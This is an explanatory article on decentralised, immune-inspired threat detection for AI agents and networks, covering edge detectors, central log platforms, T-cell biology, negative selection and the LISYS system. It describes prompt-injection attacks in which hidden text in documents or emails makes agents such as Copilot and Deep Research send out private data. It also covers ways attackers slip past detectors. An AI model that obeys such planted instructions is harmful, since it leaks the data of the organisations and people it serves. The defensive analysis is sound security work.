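# Decentralised, immune-style threat detection for AI systems

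## The proposal and the choices it contains

Decentralised, immune-style threat detection is a proposal in computer security to put a small program on every device, server workload or AI agent and let it stop attacks where they appear, much as immune cells act in the tissue where they meet an infection. In the established arrangement, machines instead send their records to one place, where software and analysts look for signs of an attack and order a response.

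Suppose a company runs a language-model agent on one of its servers to read documents from suppliers and file summaries. Such an agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools, memory and messages. One document contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to fetch the customer database and post it to an outside address. The agent obeys and begins to copy records out. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in an agent's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The same server also runs a detector, a small program that watches this one agent and judges whether it is under attack. Until now, the agent has contacted only two internal addresses. When it reads the customer table and, seconds later, opens a connection to an unknown host, the detector cuts its network access before any analyst has seen an alert. By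 then the agent has sent out some of the records, but not most of them.

The company is imaginary, but researchers have carried out similar attacks on commercial products. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two. In EchoLeak, the security firm Aim Security found that an attacker's email could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents, to retrieve other data and encode it in a request that the attacker could observe, without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers. In ShadowLeak, hidden instructions in an email caused ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to search a Gmail inbox for sensitive data and send it to an attacker's web address. The researchers reported success in all of their repeated controlled tests. That agent ran on the provider's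 side, so the outgoing request could be missing from the records of the user's browser and the employer's machines, and a detector on the employee's laptop might have had nothing to detect. Criminals have also used the method. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

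The detector also has a counterpart in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), which sets out an architecture for agents on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across fleets of servers. One layer uses a tool inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, to kill any process that tries to open a credential file it has no use for. Such tools are built on eBPF, a technique for running small verified programs in the kernel. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF because a monitor in that position can observe both the content of an agent's encrypted traffic and what the agent does to the machine. Podala Narasimha describes a design that combines existing tools, but reports no attack-success rates or running costs.

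### Morris's paragraph and the source behind it

Andréa Morris (2025), a science journalist and graduate student, proposes the most sweeping version of the idea in the preprint *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*. Morris mainly argues that people will not be able to contain a very capable AI and should negotiate with it on the basis of shared interests. Morris lists five safety problems that this approach might ease. One is the single point of failure, a component whose breakdown brings down everything that depends on it. To address this, billions of devices would each host AI "subagent detectors". These would act like cytotoxic T cells, the immune cells that kill infected cells, by finding a threat where it enters and responding on the spot, "without the need for centralized oversight". Servers close to the devices would shorten the delay, and the local response would keep one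 failure from collapsing the whole system.

Morris gives the proposal one five-sentence paragraph, hedged with "might" and "theoretically", and calls the framework theoretical and accepts that it is speculative. The technical part of the preprint covers how an AI should accept correction, an audit of its assumptions about itself, and an experiment on stability. The preprint offers no detector design and no experiment with detectors.

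Such an experiment would have to measure at least the detection rate, which is the share of attack events that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that raise one. A detector that flags 18 of 20 attacks and 100 of 100,000 harmless events has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Morris estimates neither rate. The paragraph also doesn't specify what a detector may do on its own authority. This is awkward because Morris elsewhere in the preprint asks developers to announce safety interventions in advance and obtain the AI's consent, whereas an agent whose network connection is cut by a detector in the middle of a task would have had a general warning at best.

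For the technical side, Morris cites a two-page conference paper, *Distributed Threat Intelligence at the Edge Devices* by Hasan, Alotaibi and colleagues (2024). The edge means the devices, from small sensors to full servers, that sit where people work and data arise rather than in a central data centre. In the paper's design, each device runs a lightweight machine-learning model over its own network traffic and system logs. When the model flags something, the device can block the traffic, and it sends a message to a nearby edge server. The edge server checks the report with its own model, alerts an administrator and stops the suspect device from communicating with the others. If the edge server does not recognise the attack, it passes the case to a central server that runs a large language model trained on known threats.

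The paper describes a modest setup of two Raspberry Pis (cheap single-board computers), an Android phone and one server with 64 GB of memory, with OpenAI's GPT as the central model, but reports no results from it. It argues that delay will be small because the edge server is close by, but it does not measure the delay and leaves a practical demonstration to future work. The paper only partly supports Morris. It describes detection at the edge with some local response, but the system still has oversight, since an administrator receives the alerts and a central model handles the hard cases.

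The immune comparison is also much older than either paper. *SANA* (2008) describes "artificial cells" for network protection, small mobile programs that each do one narrow job, such as checking every network packet for a certain pattern. The network holds several copies of each type, so losing one cell does not disable the protection. Old cells shut down while the machines generate new ones. Morris's additions are the number of devices and the suggestion that every detector be an AI.

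### Central monitoring and the complaints against it

Central monitoring means sending records from all machines to one place, where software and analysts judge them and order a response. It relies mainly on two kinds of product. Intelligence Community News' *NSA and partners publish SIEM and SOAR implementation guidance* explains that a SIEM platform (security information and event management) collects and correlates log data, and a SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) uses that data to respond to malicious activity. Australian, American and other agencies published the guidance in May 2025 to help organisations buy and run these systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) points out that without a central store, an investigator has to log in to each machine and gather evidence by hand.

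Critics of centralised detection object to the delay, the volume of data, and the single point of failure. All three complaints appear in the outline of *Cyber Resilient Decentralized Agentic Security Operation Center (SOC)*, a research project at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST).

A central system may respond too slowly, because a record has to travel to the centre and be analysed before an order comes back, while a capable attacker keeps moving. In the opening case, customer records leave the server throughout that round trip. But a central system need not wait for a person at every step. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automating certain responses because this shortens the average time to respond. Transport and analysis still take time, and whether that matters depends on how quickly the attack does its damage.

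Many vendors charge by the amount of data a customer feeds into the platform, according to Petri's *CISA Releases Strategic Guidance to Strengthen SIEM and SOAR Deployment*, and the charges add up quickly in a large organisation. A centre with too much data to process also responds slowly to new threats. Hasan and colleagues would have devices send only suspicious traffic and log changes. This saves bandwidth, but events that look harmless on their own device never reach anyone who could compare them with events elsewhere.

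The single point of failure is the complaint closest to Morris's concern, because an attacker who disables the centre disables detection everywhere at once. *A Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Snort IDS Nodes* (2025) lists this drawback in a comparison of architectures, but it also lists complex configuration, management overhead and possible data-security problems as drawbacks of distributed systems. Edge devices are also hard to defend. Strangers can often physically reach them, and their built-in software may go without security updates for long periods, as *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) observes. A company that moves detection to these devices replaces one target it can guard well with many that it guards less well.

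These complaints are old. *A Survey of Distributed Intrusion Detection Approaches*, from 2005, already listed the single point of failure, the bottleneck and the slow response, and found that completely distributed systems were much rarer and less developed than the alternatives. In *A Distributed Intrusion Detection System Using Cooperating Agents*, Sen (2011) pointed out that most systems called "distributed" still sent their data to a centre for analysis. Sen built a prototype without any central analysis and reported that it detected intrusions. Two decades after the survey, national security agencies still help organisations to collect their logs centrally. The complaints are fair, but they have not been enough on their own to displace the central platform.

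### Four jobs, each central or local

Sen's point suggests asking which parts of any design are decentralised. Four jobs can each be done at the centre or at the edge.

- **Sensing** is the collection of evidence. One probe at a company's internet gateway is central sensing; a program on every server is local sensing.
- **Deciding** is the judgement that the evidence amounts to an attack and calls for a certain action.
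- **Responding** is the action, such as blocking, isolating or restarting. It is a local response when the detector or its host acts on its own authority.
- **Setting the rules** covers who writes the criteria for an attack, who trains the model behind them and who sends out updates.

Engineers who build self-adaptive software, which adjusts itself while it runs, make a similar division. In their model, a system monitors, analyses, plans and executes, and these four functions share a body of knowledge. "Deciding" covers both analysis and planning in this model, and the rules are part of the shared knowledge. *Decentralized Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) surveys systems in which several components share the work of one or more functions. *IoT-based Emergency Evacuation Systems* (2020) adopts six patterns from Weyns and colleagues. In one of them, a common hybrid, many local components monitor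 and execute while one central component analyses and plans, much as in a log platform with automated response.

| Design | Sensing | Deciding | Responding | Setting the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central log platform with automated response | Local records, which machines send to the centre | Central | Central order, local execution | Central |
| Kernel rule in Podala Narasimha | Local | Local, by a fixed rule | Local: kills the process | Central |
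| Hasan and colleagues | Local | Device, then edge server, then central model | Device blocks traffic; edge server isolates the device | Largely central |
| Morris | Local | Local | Local | Not stated |

The kernel rule is the closest of these to the detector in the opening case. It acts without human approval but has no discretion, because engineers wrote it beforehand and keep it in a repository for the whole organisation. The rest of Podala Narasimha's architecture is more centralised. Analysts compare the agents' logged actions with a baseline, and the people in charge follow a rehearsed procedure to disable an agent altogether.

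Detectors can also reach decisions in more than two ways. *A Taxonomy of Network Threats and the Effect of Current Datasets* (2018) distinguishes nodes that judge only their own data, nodes that detect intrusions individually but also contribute to a joint decision, and hierarchies in which a root node decides. Hasan and colleagues propose something close to a hierarchy. Morris's T-cell image suggests detectors that judge alone, though the paragraph containing it would also fit a cooperative scheme.

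The grid helps because each complaint against central monitoring concerns particular columns. A design reduces delay only if it moves both deciding and responding away from the centre, since a detector that spots an attack at once but has to wait for permission to act saves little time. Deciding locally can reduce the volume of data sent to headquarters, even if the order to respond still comes from there. The single point of failure is harder to remove. A company can move the first three jobs to every server it owns and still distribute one set of rules, and then a mistake in that set, or an attacker with access to it, reaches all the detectors together. But shared rules are also how a lesson from one attacked server gets to the others before the attacker does. Morris's paragraph doesn't cover how rules are distributed, though a design with billions of detectors would probably have to specify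 it.

### Three meanings of "for AI systems"

Threat detection "for AI systems" can mean that AI does the detecting, that AI is what is being protected, or that AI is the attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes nearly the same distinctions in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues from December 2025. Its three focus areas, which NIST illustrates as overlapping circles, are "Defend" (using AI for cyber defence), "Secure" (protecting the components of AI systems) and "Thwart" (countering attacks that use AI).

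They overlap in the opening case because the agent is first the victim of the poisoned document and then the attacker's instrument. Podala Narasimha's threat model starts at the second stage, assuming that after a successful injection the adversary fully controls which tools the agent uses and how. The detector then protects the company from the agent. Cutting the network connection does this well, but it leaves the agent's instructions corrupt and stops its legitimate work. When the attacker is an AI, the defending side need not include any AI. The target might be an ordinary payroll database, and the detector might be a list of forbidden actions. Morris's wording covers AI detectors and a joint system of humans and AI that needs protection, but it does not specify the attacker.

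A detector that is itself a language model can also be fooled by the poisoned document it reads. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) limits what such a model can do. Its defensive agents can submit only reports in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries out only actions from a list that comes with each agent. The researchers tested a working implementation in a small simulated company network, running 18 trials of an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. In 13 trials (72%), the agent ordered a valid network block and contained the attack. In four, the output failed the format check, and in one, the agent decided to take no action. Every trial included an attack, so the trials did not measure the false-alarm rate.

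## What the immune system does, and what carries over

The cytotoxic T cell in Morris's comparison kills infected cells where it finds them, without central direction from any organ. But before it can act against a new virus, it has to mature in one specialised organ and become active in another. Biology's support for a purely local defence therefore depends on what happens in those two organs.

### One infection, from skin to memory

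Suppose vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine, enters the body through a scratch. *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1998) explains that intact skin would have kept it out, and that acidity and temperature stop some other microbes that get past the skin. The innate immune system responds at once, and its scavenger cells, such as macrophages, swallow foreign particles and debris whether or not the body has met this virus before. The adaptive immune system, which includes T cells, takes a few days to mobilise, according to *Immune tolerance* (2025), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in medicine.

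By then some of the virus is inside skin cells, where T cells can't reach it, because they bind only to structures on a cell's surface. But an infected cell breaks up samples of the proteins it contains, and carrier molecules called MHC bring the fragments, including viral ones, to the surface. A killer T cell (also called a cytotoxic T cell) has receptors of one shape. If they fit a viral fragment, the T cell can bind to it.

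Very few T cells will fit, because the body assembles each receptor from a random combination of gene segments. *Is the exquisite specificity of lymphocytes generated by thymic selection* estimates that between one in 100,000 and one in a million naive killer T cells, those that have not yet met their target, match a typical viral fragment. *The T Cell Receptor* reports a count of 351 naive cells matching one much-studied fragment in a whole mouse. One of them is very unlikely to be next to the scratch.

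Lymph nodes bring T cells together with evidence of infection. The nodes continuously receive cells, protein fragments and microbes from the surrounding tissue, as *Cytotoxic T Cells* describes, while naive T cells keep circulating between the blood and the nodes. In a vaccinia infection of the skin, dendritic cells and macrophages in the nearest node capture virus that arrives in the lymph and display its fragments, according to *T Cell Surveillance during Cutaneous Viral Infections*. Dendritic cells specialise in this display. Because a match is so rare, each dendritic cell has to scan many T cells, as *Role of T Cell-To-Dendritic Cell Chemoattraction in T Cell Priming Initiation* notes in setting up a simulation of the search.

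A matching T cell starts to divide if it also receives certain other signals. Within a week it can produce 1,000 to 10,000 daughter cells, according to *Impact of secondary TCR engagement on the heterogeneity*. If all 351 cells did so, the mouse would have about 350,000 to 3.5 million matching killer cells. These leave the node, travel to the infected tissue and kill the cells that display the fragment, which is the only step that resembles Morris's picture.

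As the virus disappears, most of the new killer cells die. The Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025) explains that regulatory T cells help to calm the response so that it does not continue at full speed after the threat has gone. A small number of long-lived memory cells remain, and some of them stay in the tissue. In the interview *Jonathan Yewdell Discusses Viral Immunology, Vaccine Development, Navigating a Scientific Career*, the immunologist says that memory cells are much easier to activate than naive cells. A resident memory cell is probably the closest thing in the body to Morris's detector, since it is already on site and reacts quickly. But it can do this only because an ancestor was exposed to the virus earlier and became active in a lymphoid organ.

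### How the body avoids attacking itself

Random assembly of gene segments could in theory yield more than 10<sup>15</sup> different receptors, but some of these fit the body's own proteins. Immunologists call the body's own material "self" and foreign material "non-self". Tolerance is the state in which the immune system leaves self alone.

The thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, tests T cells before they enter circulation. A gene called AIRE makes cells in the thymus produce proteins that otherwise occur only in particular tissues, so T cells can be tested against proteins from distant organs without leaving the thymus. T cells that bind strongly to these proteins die, though some T cells that react to the body's own proteins still get through. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (1997), in *Computer Immunology*, write that only 2% of the immature T cells entering the thymus complete the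 process, though at the time nobody knew how many of the losses came from binding to the body's own proteins.

Those cells then face a second safeguard. To activate a naive T cell, the dendritic cell must present both a fragment that fits the T cell's receptor and another molecule that binds a separate receptor. In 1987 Mark Jenkins and Ron Schwartz showed that a T cell becomes unresponsive if it gets the first signal without the second. The danger theory, an influential account of when dendritic cells give the second signal, ties it to signs of damage. Killer T cells often also depend on helper T cells, which support other immune cells. *Durable CD8 T Cell Memory against SARS-CoV-2 by Prime/Boost and Multi-Dose Vaccination* describes how a helper T cell first has to recognise a fragment on the dendritic cell and "license" it. Most of this checking happens before activation, and once activated,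 a killer T cell needs little more than the fit between receptor and fragment to attack an infected cell.

Regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells, are a further safeguard. In 1969 Yasuaki Nishizuka and Teruyo Sakakura removed the thymus from mice three days after birth. The animals' immune systems attacked their ovaries, stomachs and thyroids, a surprising result because removing the thymus would be expected to reduce T cells and weaken immunity. Shimon Sakaguchi spent years looking for the reason, and in 1995 his group took helper-type T cells from healthy mice, removed those that carried a surface marker called CD25, and injected the rest into mice that had no thymus. The recipients developed autoimmune disease in several organs, but not if the researchers added the missing CD25 cells soon afterwards. The missing cells were regulatory T cells.

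Autoimmune disease is a failure of tolerance, and a fault in a single gene can cause it. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell traced a lethal autoimmune disease in one strain of mice to Foxp3, a gene that regulatory T cells depend on. Mutations in the human version cause IPEX, which kills young boys unless they receive a stem cell transplant. The body makes many regulatory T cells, but they all rely on this gene, so one defect disables them all. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many components fail at once because they share a cause. Adding more of the same component does not help, so a proposal that relies on billions of detectors to avoid a single point of failure is still vulnerable if those detectors share a flaw.

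Regulatory T cells can also suppress immune responses that the body needs. Some tumours attract large numbers of these cells, which shield them from the rest of the immune system.

### The design principles of 1997

Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, computer scientists at the University of New Mexico, argued that conventional security assumes people can correctly specify a security policy, write programs and configure machines. In practice all three assumptions are false, not least because vendors, administrators and users keep changing the system. The researchers therefore proposed accepting imperfect security and adding an adaptive layer behind the passwords and firewalls. Their model was the immune system, which is reliable as a whole even though its parts are not.

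*Principles of a Computer Immune System*, presented at a 1997 workshop, lists twelve principles. Five bear directly on decentralised detection, and the last column of the table gives the main difficulty with each.

| Principle | In the body | Proposal for computers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | T cells and related cells establish locally that there is an infection | Many detectors, with no coordinator whose loss stops detection | T cells depend on shared organs before they can act |
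| Diversity | People differ in their receptors and MHC molecules | Each site has its own detectors or its own version of the software | Identical software is cheaper to build and maintain |
| Disposability | Any cell can die, and a new one replaces it | Processes can end and restart without harm to the whole | Some machines have no substitute |
| Autonomy | The immune system needs no outside management | Computers handle most security problems automatically | A wrong response harms whoever relies on the machine |
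| No secure component | Microbes attack immune cells too, and other immune cells respond | Detectors watch one another, since an attacker can capture any of them | A captured detector can accuse healthy ones |

The researchers were more cautious about autonomy than the table suggests. They did not expect computers to become as independent as the immune system and did not necessarily want them to. They also said many of the principles were already familiar in computer security, although no existing system combined more than a few.

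The remaining principles include using several layers and accepting imperfect detection, and the second depends on the first. Forrest and colleagues preferred missing an attack to raising a false alarm, because another layer might still catch the attack. This reasoning fails for a detector that is the only defence on its device.

Most of this was only a design. The group had run preliminary experiments on recognising abnormal behaviour in three Unix programs and on detecting changes to files, but had not tested an immune system on a whole network. For that, they sketched mobile "lymphocytes" (named after the immune cells that include T cells), small programs that would move between computers, each looking for one pattern of abnormal behaviour. A lymphocyte that found its pattern could respond without a central server and then copy itself to search other machines.

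In the same sketch, Somayaji and colleagues also suggest reserving one computer, or a set of them, "as a thymus for the network", which would select the lymphocytes and send them out. Three of the four jobs in any detection system (sensing, deciding and responding) are local in this design, but the fourth, setting the rules, is central. An attacker who captured the thymus could therefore choose the detectors, whereas the biological model in the paper has no single point of failure.

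### Where bodies and computers differ

The body loses almost nothing by killing an infected skin cell, because cell production balances cell death. Somayaji and colleagues recognised that shutting down a computer is often more disruptive. In their most ambitious design, special machines isolate, reboot or shut down any computer that behaves abnormally. They say this requires most computers on the network to be somewhat interchangeable. A company with forty identical web servers meets this condition and can restart one at the first suspicion, but a hospital with only one medication database does not. The document-reading agent in the opening case falls in between, because a fresh copy can replace it within moments but any half-finished work may be lost.

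The body's definition of self is also fairly stable. Its proteins come from genes that stay largely the same throughout life, so a T cell that passed screening in the thymus will usually remain safe. Pregnancy is one exception, when regulatory T cells help to prevent rejection of the foetus. Software's normal behaviour changes with every update, new user and new habit. Forrest and colleagues recorded everyday use of lpr, a Unix printing program, and found 171 distinct patterns after one month and 354 after four. Most of the growth came from network errors under heavy load. A detector that had stopped learning after the first month would not have recognised the 183 later patterns, even though they were normal. Normal behaviour is probably even harder to define for modern AI agents, because a new instruction in plain language can change what an agent does from one task to the next.

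The obvious remedy is to keep retraining the detector, but this gives attackers a chance to influence what it learns to accept. In 1953 Peter Medawar and colleagues injected mouse foetuses with cells from another strain. After birth, the mice accepted skin grafts from that strain and rejected grafts from a third. Their immune systems had come to treat the foreign cells as self because the cells were present while tolerance was forming. A detector could make the same mistake if it learns what is normal on a machine that already has an intruder, and a detector that never stops learning is always at risk. Somayaji and colleagues acknowledged that malicious users could "train" their system.

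Human attackers can study a defence and look for ways around it. Viruses evolve countermeasures too, so the difference is mainly one of speed. Some viral countermeasures interfere with the meeting of dendritic cells and T cells in the lymph node. *Fibroblastic reticular cells direct the initiation of T cell responses via CD44* describes a mouse cytomegalovirus protein that hinders the movement of dendritic cells. Mice infected with a version of the virus that lacked this protein produced significantly more killer T cells against it. Such countermeasures evolve over many generations of virus, whereas a person can obtain a copy of a commercial detector, try attacks on it in private until one gets through, and use that attack on every customer the same afternoon.

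The body's main defence against this problem is diversity across the population. People have different MHC molecules, so a virus that escapes one person's T cells may not escape another's. This protects the species, but individuals with the wrong molecules still die. A company would not accept losing its network just because other companies' networks survived. It could give each of its sites different detectors, as Forrest and colleagues proposed, so that losing one site does not mean losing them all, but its staff would then have to maintain and test many versions.

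The immune system also has no secrets to protect. Somayaji and colleagues call this probably the most important limitation of their analogy. Survival requires the body to stay intact and keep working, whereas computer security also has to keep information confidential. In the opening case, the agent could send out the entire customer database without damaging the server, so by the immune system's standard little harm would have been done. A body can clear an infection and regrow the tissue it lost, but a company cannot take back records that someone has already copied. A defence that tolerates some loss before it responds therefore suits attacks that disrupt service better than attacks that steal data.

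### Central preparation for local killing

In the immune system, Forrest and colleagues write, "there is no centralized control that initiates or manages a response". This is right in the sense that no organ directs the killing. T cells do not get instructions from a lymph node about which skin cell to attack. The immune system also has no equivalent of a company's central log server for an attacker to target. The body has hundreds of lymph nodes, so losing a few does little harm, and it can manage even without a spleen.

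T cells are distributed when they kill, but first they all go through selection in the thymus and then are activated in organs that collect evidence from a wide area. Regulatory T cells follow much the same route. The Nobel Prize background describes them as acquiring their power centrally and using it in the tissues.

Some tumours are a partial exception. *CD8⁺ T Cell infiltration and spatial organization in cancer* describes clusters of immune cells that can form in or next to a lung cancer and activate killer T cells there, without a lymph node. But these clusters are also organised meeting places, where dendritic cells present evidence to T cells. They pool evidence closer to the threat, much as the nearby edge server does in the design by Hasan and colleagues.

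The innate immune system is a better model for a detector that works alone. A macrophage can swallow a microbe on contact, without first being activated in a lymph node. But its criteria are general, and they come from a genome it shares with every other macrophage in the body. Of the four jobs, only the first three are local. The closest software counterpart is the kernel rule in Podala Narasimha's architecture.

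The T-cell comparison supports local response, but it does not show that a defence can work without shared training or pooled evidence. To work like T cells, Morris's detectors would need equivalents of the thymus and the lymph nodes, and the paragraph that proposes the detectors includes neither.

Software may not need these things for the same reasons. The body pools because it cannot keep every receptor in every patch of skin. A human has around a trillion T cells with between a million and 100 billion different receptors, according to *Naive CD8+ T-cell precursors display structured TCR repertoires*, so any one receptor is absent from most places most of the time. Detection rules are easy to copy, and an ordinary laptop can hold millions of patterns. A software detector may therefore have on its own disk what a T cell has to travel to a node to get. But someone still has to discover each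 pattern, check that it does not match legitimate programs, and send it out.

The thymus screens T cells before they meet an infection, so a T cell in the skin can kill infected cells without contact with the thymus. A network could likewise train and test its detectors centrally, then let them act even when they can't reach the centre. If an attacker knocked out the centre during an attack, new lessons would stop spreading, but the detectors already in place would keep working. This would not protect against an attacker who had already compromised the centre.

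## How a local detector decides

*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes a way to detect changes to computer data, modelled on how the thymus screens T cells. In this method, now called negative selection, a program generates random patterns, discards those that match normal data, and keeps the rest. If a surviving pattern later matches data on the machine, that data was not in the normal set. The researchers call each surviving pattern a "detector", but "pattern" is clearer because a program needs a set of them to guard a machine.

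Another rule from immunology is to respond to signs of damage, whether or not the cause is new. A device can apply either rule without getting a verdict from a central server.

### Negative selection

In the paper's first example, the program splits the 32 bits of data it protects into eight four-bit strings: 0010, 1000, 1001, 0000, 0100, 0010, 1001 and 0011. It then generates 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001 at random. It discards 1000 and 1001 because they occur in the data, and keeps 0111 and 0101. If a virus later changes the last data string from 0011 to 0111, the changed string matches one of the two kept strings and the program reports a change.

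Exact matches become too rare as strings get longer, since there are over four billion strings of 32 bits. Forrest and colleagues therefore count two strings as matching if they agree in at least r consecutive positions. ABADCBAB and CAGDCBBA agree in three positions in a row (DCB), so they match if r is 3 but not if r is 4. As r increases, more random patterns avoid matching any of the normal data, but each pattern covers fewer strings.

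The probability P that two random strings match is approximately

P ≈ m<sup>−r</sup> [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

where m is the number of symbols in the alphabet and l is the length of the strings. A run of r agreements starts at the first position with probability m<sup>−r</sup>. It can also start at any of l − r later positions, provided that the strings disagree just before it, which has probability (m − 1)/m. The formula adds up these chances. It slightly overstates P, because it counts a pair of strings with two separate runs twice. For strings of 32 bits and r = 8, it gives 13/256, or about 0.051, and the exact value is 0.0502.

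If a detector holds N patterns, the chance that all of them miss a random change is (1 − P)<sup>N</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−PN</sup>. To reduce this chance to a chosen level P<sub>f</sub>, the detector needs −ln(P<sub>f</sub>)/P patterns. For P<sub>f</sub> = 0.1, that is 2.303/0.051, or about 45. The formula does not depend on the amount of protected data, so in theory 45 patterns protect a long file as well as a short one.

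The amount of data does matter when the program generates the patterns. A candidate survives only if it misses every one of the N<sub>s</sub> normal strings, which has probability (1 − P)<sup>N<sub>s</sub></sup>. The number of candidates is therefore

−ln(P<sub>f</sub>) / [P (1 − P)<sup>N<sub>s</sub></sup>]

With 50 normal strings, about one candidate in 14 survives, and the program must generate about 614 candidates. With 250 normal strings, only one in 455,000 survives, and the program must generate 20.7 million. Using the exact value of P lowers these totals to 602 and 17.9 million. Forrest and colleagues saw some benefit in needing this much computation, because an attacker who altered the data would find it very hard to produce a new set of patterns for the altered data.

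The number of candidates explodes only if r stays at 8 while the data grow. Forrest and colleagues point out that this number is lowest when P is about 1/N<sub>s</sub>, and a designer can get close to that value by raising r. The table applies their formulas to 32-bit strings with a 10% chance of missing a random change.

| r | P | Patterns needed | Candidates for 50 normal strings | Candidates for 250 normal strings |
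|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0508 | 45 | 614 | 20.7 million |
| 10 | 0.0117 | 196 | 354 | 3,743 |
| 12 | 0.0027 | 857 | 981 | 1,679 |

With r = 12, the detector has to store and check 19 times as many patterns, but preparing them for 250 strings takes fewer than 2,000 candidates. Storing 857 strings of 32 bits takes less than four kilobytes. The designer has to know roughly how much normal data there will be, and start again with a new r if the amount grows a lot.

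Forrest and colleagues tested the formulas on random strings, running each setting 1,000 times. With 128 protected strings and r = 8, the program needed 34,915 candidates on average, close to the predicted 33,561. But its 46 patterns missed 15.7% of changes, compared with the predicted 9.4%.

Real programs were much easier to protect. In one experiment, a simple virus infected more.com, a small DOS program of 655 strings. With r = 9, ten patterns detected the infection in all 100 trials. Finding them took an average of 7,274 candidates, while the formula would have predicted about 107 million. Forrest and colleagues explain that real programs are not collections of random strings. The virus also altered many strings at once, which gave the patterns many chances to match. The formulas are therefore a good guide to how the computation required grows, but their estimates for a particular machine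 can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

### Different patterns at different sites

The formulas also show how much it helps to give each site its own patterns, as Forrest and colleagues proposed. If each site misses an attack with probability P<sub>f</sub> and the misses are independent, all N<sub>t</sub> sites miss it with probability P<sub>f</sub> raised to the power N<sub>t</sub>. In one test, the researchers changed a single instruction in a compiled program, and a set of 50 patterns missed the change 62% of the time. They calculate that five independent sets would all miss it only 9.2% of the time. Five copies of the same set would still miss it 62% of the time, because identical sets miss the same changes.

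This calculation counts an alarm at any one site as a success. This is reasonable for a virus that reaches all five sites, as long as the site that raises the alarm can warn the others. But an attacker who wants only one company's customer table only has to get past that company's patterns, and still succeeds 62% of the time.

The sites' gaps also have to differ, and random generation does not guarantee this. Suppose the normal strings are 110 and 011, and r is 2. The detector should flag 111, which is not normal. A pattern that matches 111 must start or end with 11. If it starts with 11, it also matches 110, and if it ends with 11, it also matches 011. The program discards it either way, so no valid pattern can match 111, however many candidates the program tries. Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, call such a string a hole. Sites that use the same rule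 and the same normal data have the same holes.

Hofmeyr and Forrest's remedy is to have each site rearrange the data in its own way before looking for matches. If one site swaps the last two positions, the normal strings become 101 and 011, while 111 stays the same. The pattern 110 now matches 111 in its first two positions and matches neither normal string, so this site can detect 111 even though the first site could not. They compare this to the differences in MHC molecules between people. In their simulations, using several representations improved detection of abnormal strings that resembled normal ones by up to a factor of three.

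### LISYS, a network without a thymus

Hofmeyr and Forrest built these ideas into LISYS, an intrusion detection system for a network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. LISYS monitors the first packet of each connection. It compresses the address of the computer that opens the connection, the address of the one that receives it and the service involved into a 49-bit string. LISYS treats frequent connections as self.

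Each of the 50 computers holds 100 patterns, with r set to 12. A new pattern spends four days on probation and is deleted if it matches anything in that time. Probation replaces the thymus, which Somayaji and colleagues had wanted to imitate with a reserved computer. Hofmeyr and Forrest rejected a central thymus because it would be a single point of failure. Their method assumes that attacks are rare, because if an intruder is active throughout the four days, the system deletes the patterns that would have matched the attack.

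A pattern that survives probation raises an alarm only after ten matches, and its match count falls by about one a day. Mature patterns last two weeks on average before new random ones replace them, so the gaps in coverage keep changing. When one pattern starts to find matches, the other patterns on that computer temporarily need fewer matches to raise an alarm.

When LISYS raises an alarm, a human operator has one day to confirm that the connection is abnormal. If the operator confirms it, the pattern can compete to become a memory pattern, which lives much longer and needs only one match. If the operator does nothing, LISYS deletes the pattern. The researchers describe this as a crude version of the second signal that a T cell needs, and they point out that false alarms require no work from the operator. But the rule also deletes good patterns if a real attack happens while the operator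 is away for a day.

To test LISYS, Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded 2.3 million connections over 50 days. They removed traffic such as visits to web and file servers, which constantly communicate with new computers and so have no stable normal behaviour. This left 1.5 million connections, containing 3,900 distinct strings. For the attacks, they used logs of seven real incidents on the same network. Most were probes for weak points, and at least one involved a break-in on an internal computer.

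LISYS detected all seven incidents and raised an average of 1.76 false alarms a day. The network had about 25,000 connections a day, so the false-alarm rate was about 0.007%. These are averages over 30 simulations based on the recorded traffic. The researchers had tried a working prototype on the network, but the published results all come from the simulations. LISYS took no action against the attacks because Hofmeyr and Forrest had not yet added local response.

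Much of the low false-alarm rate came from caution. Requiring ten matches instead of one reduced false alarms almost tenfold, and human confirmation reduced them by a factor of three. Shortening probation from four days to half a day raised false alarms from 1.7 to 15 a day. Memory helped LISYS raise its detection rate on 1,000 artificial abnormal connections from 25% the first time to 75% when they came back 20 days later.

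Attackers can exploit this caution by making too few abnormal connections to reach the threshold, or by spreading them over so many days that the count keeps falling before it gets there. Hofmeyr and Forrest acknowledge both weaknesses, and also that LISYS can't detect attacks on the web and file services whose traffic they removed. At many companies, the machines running those services would be the most exposed.

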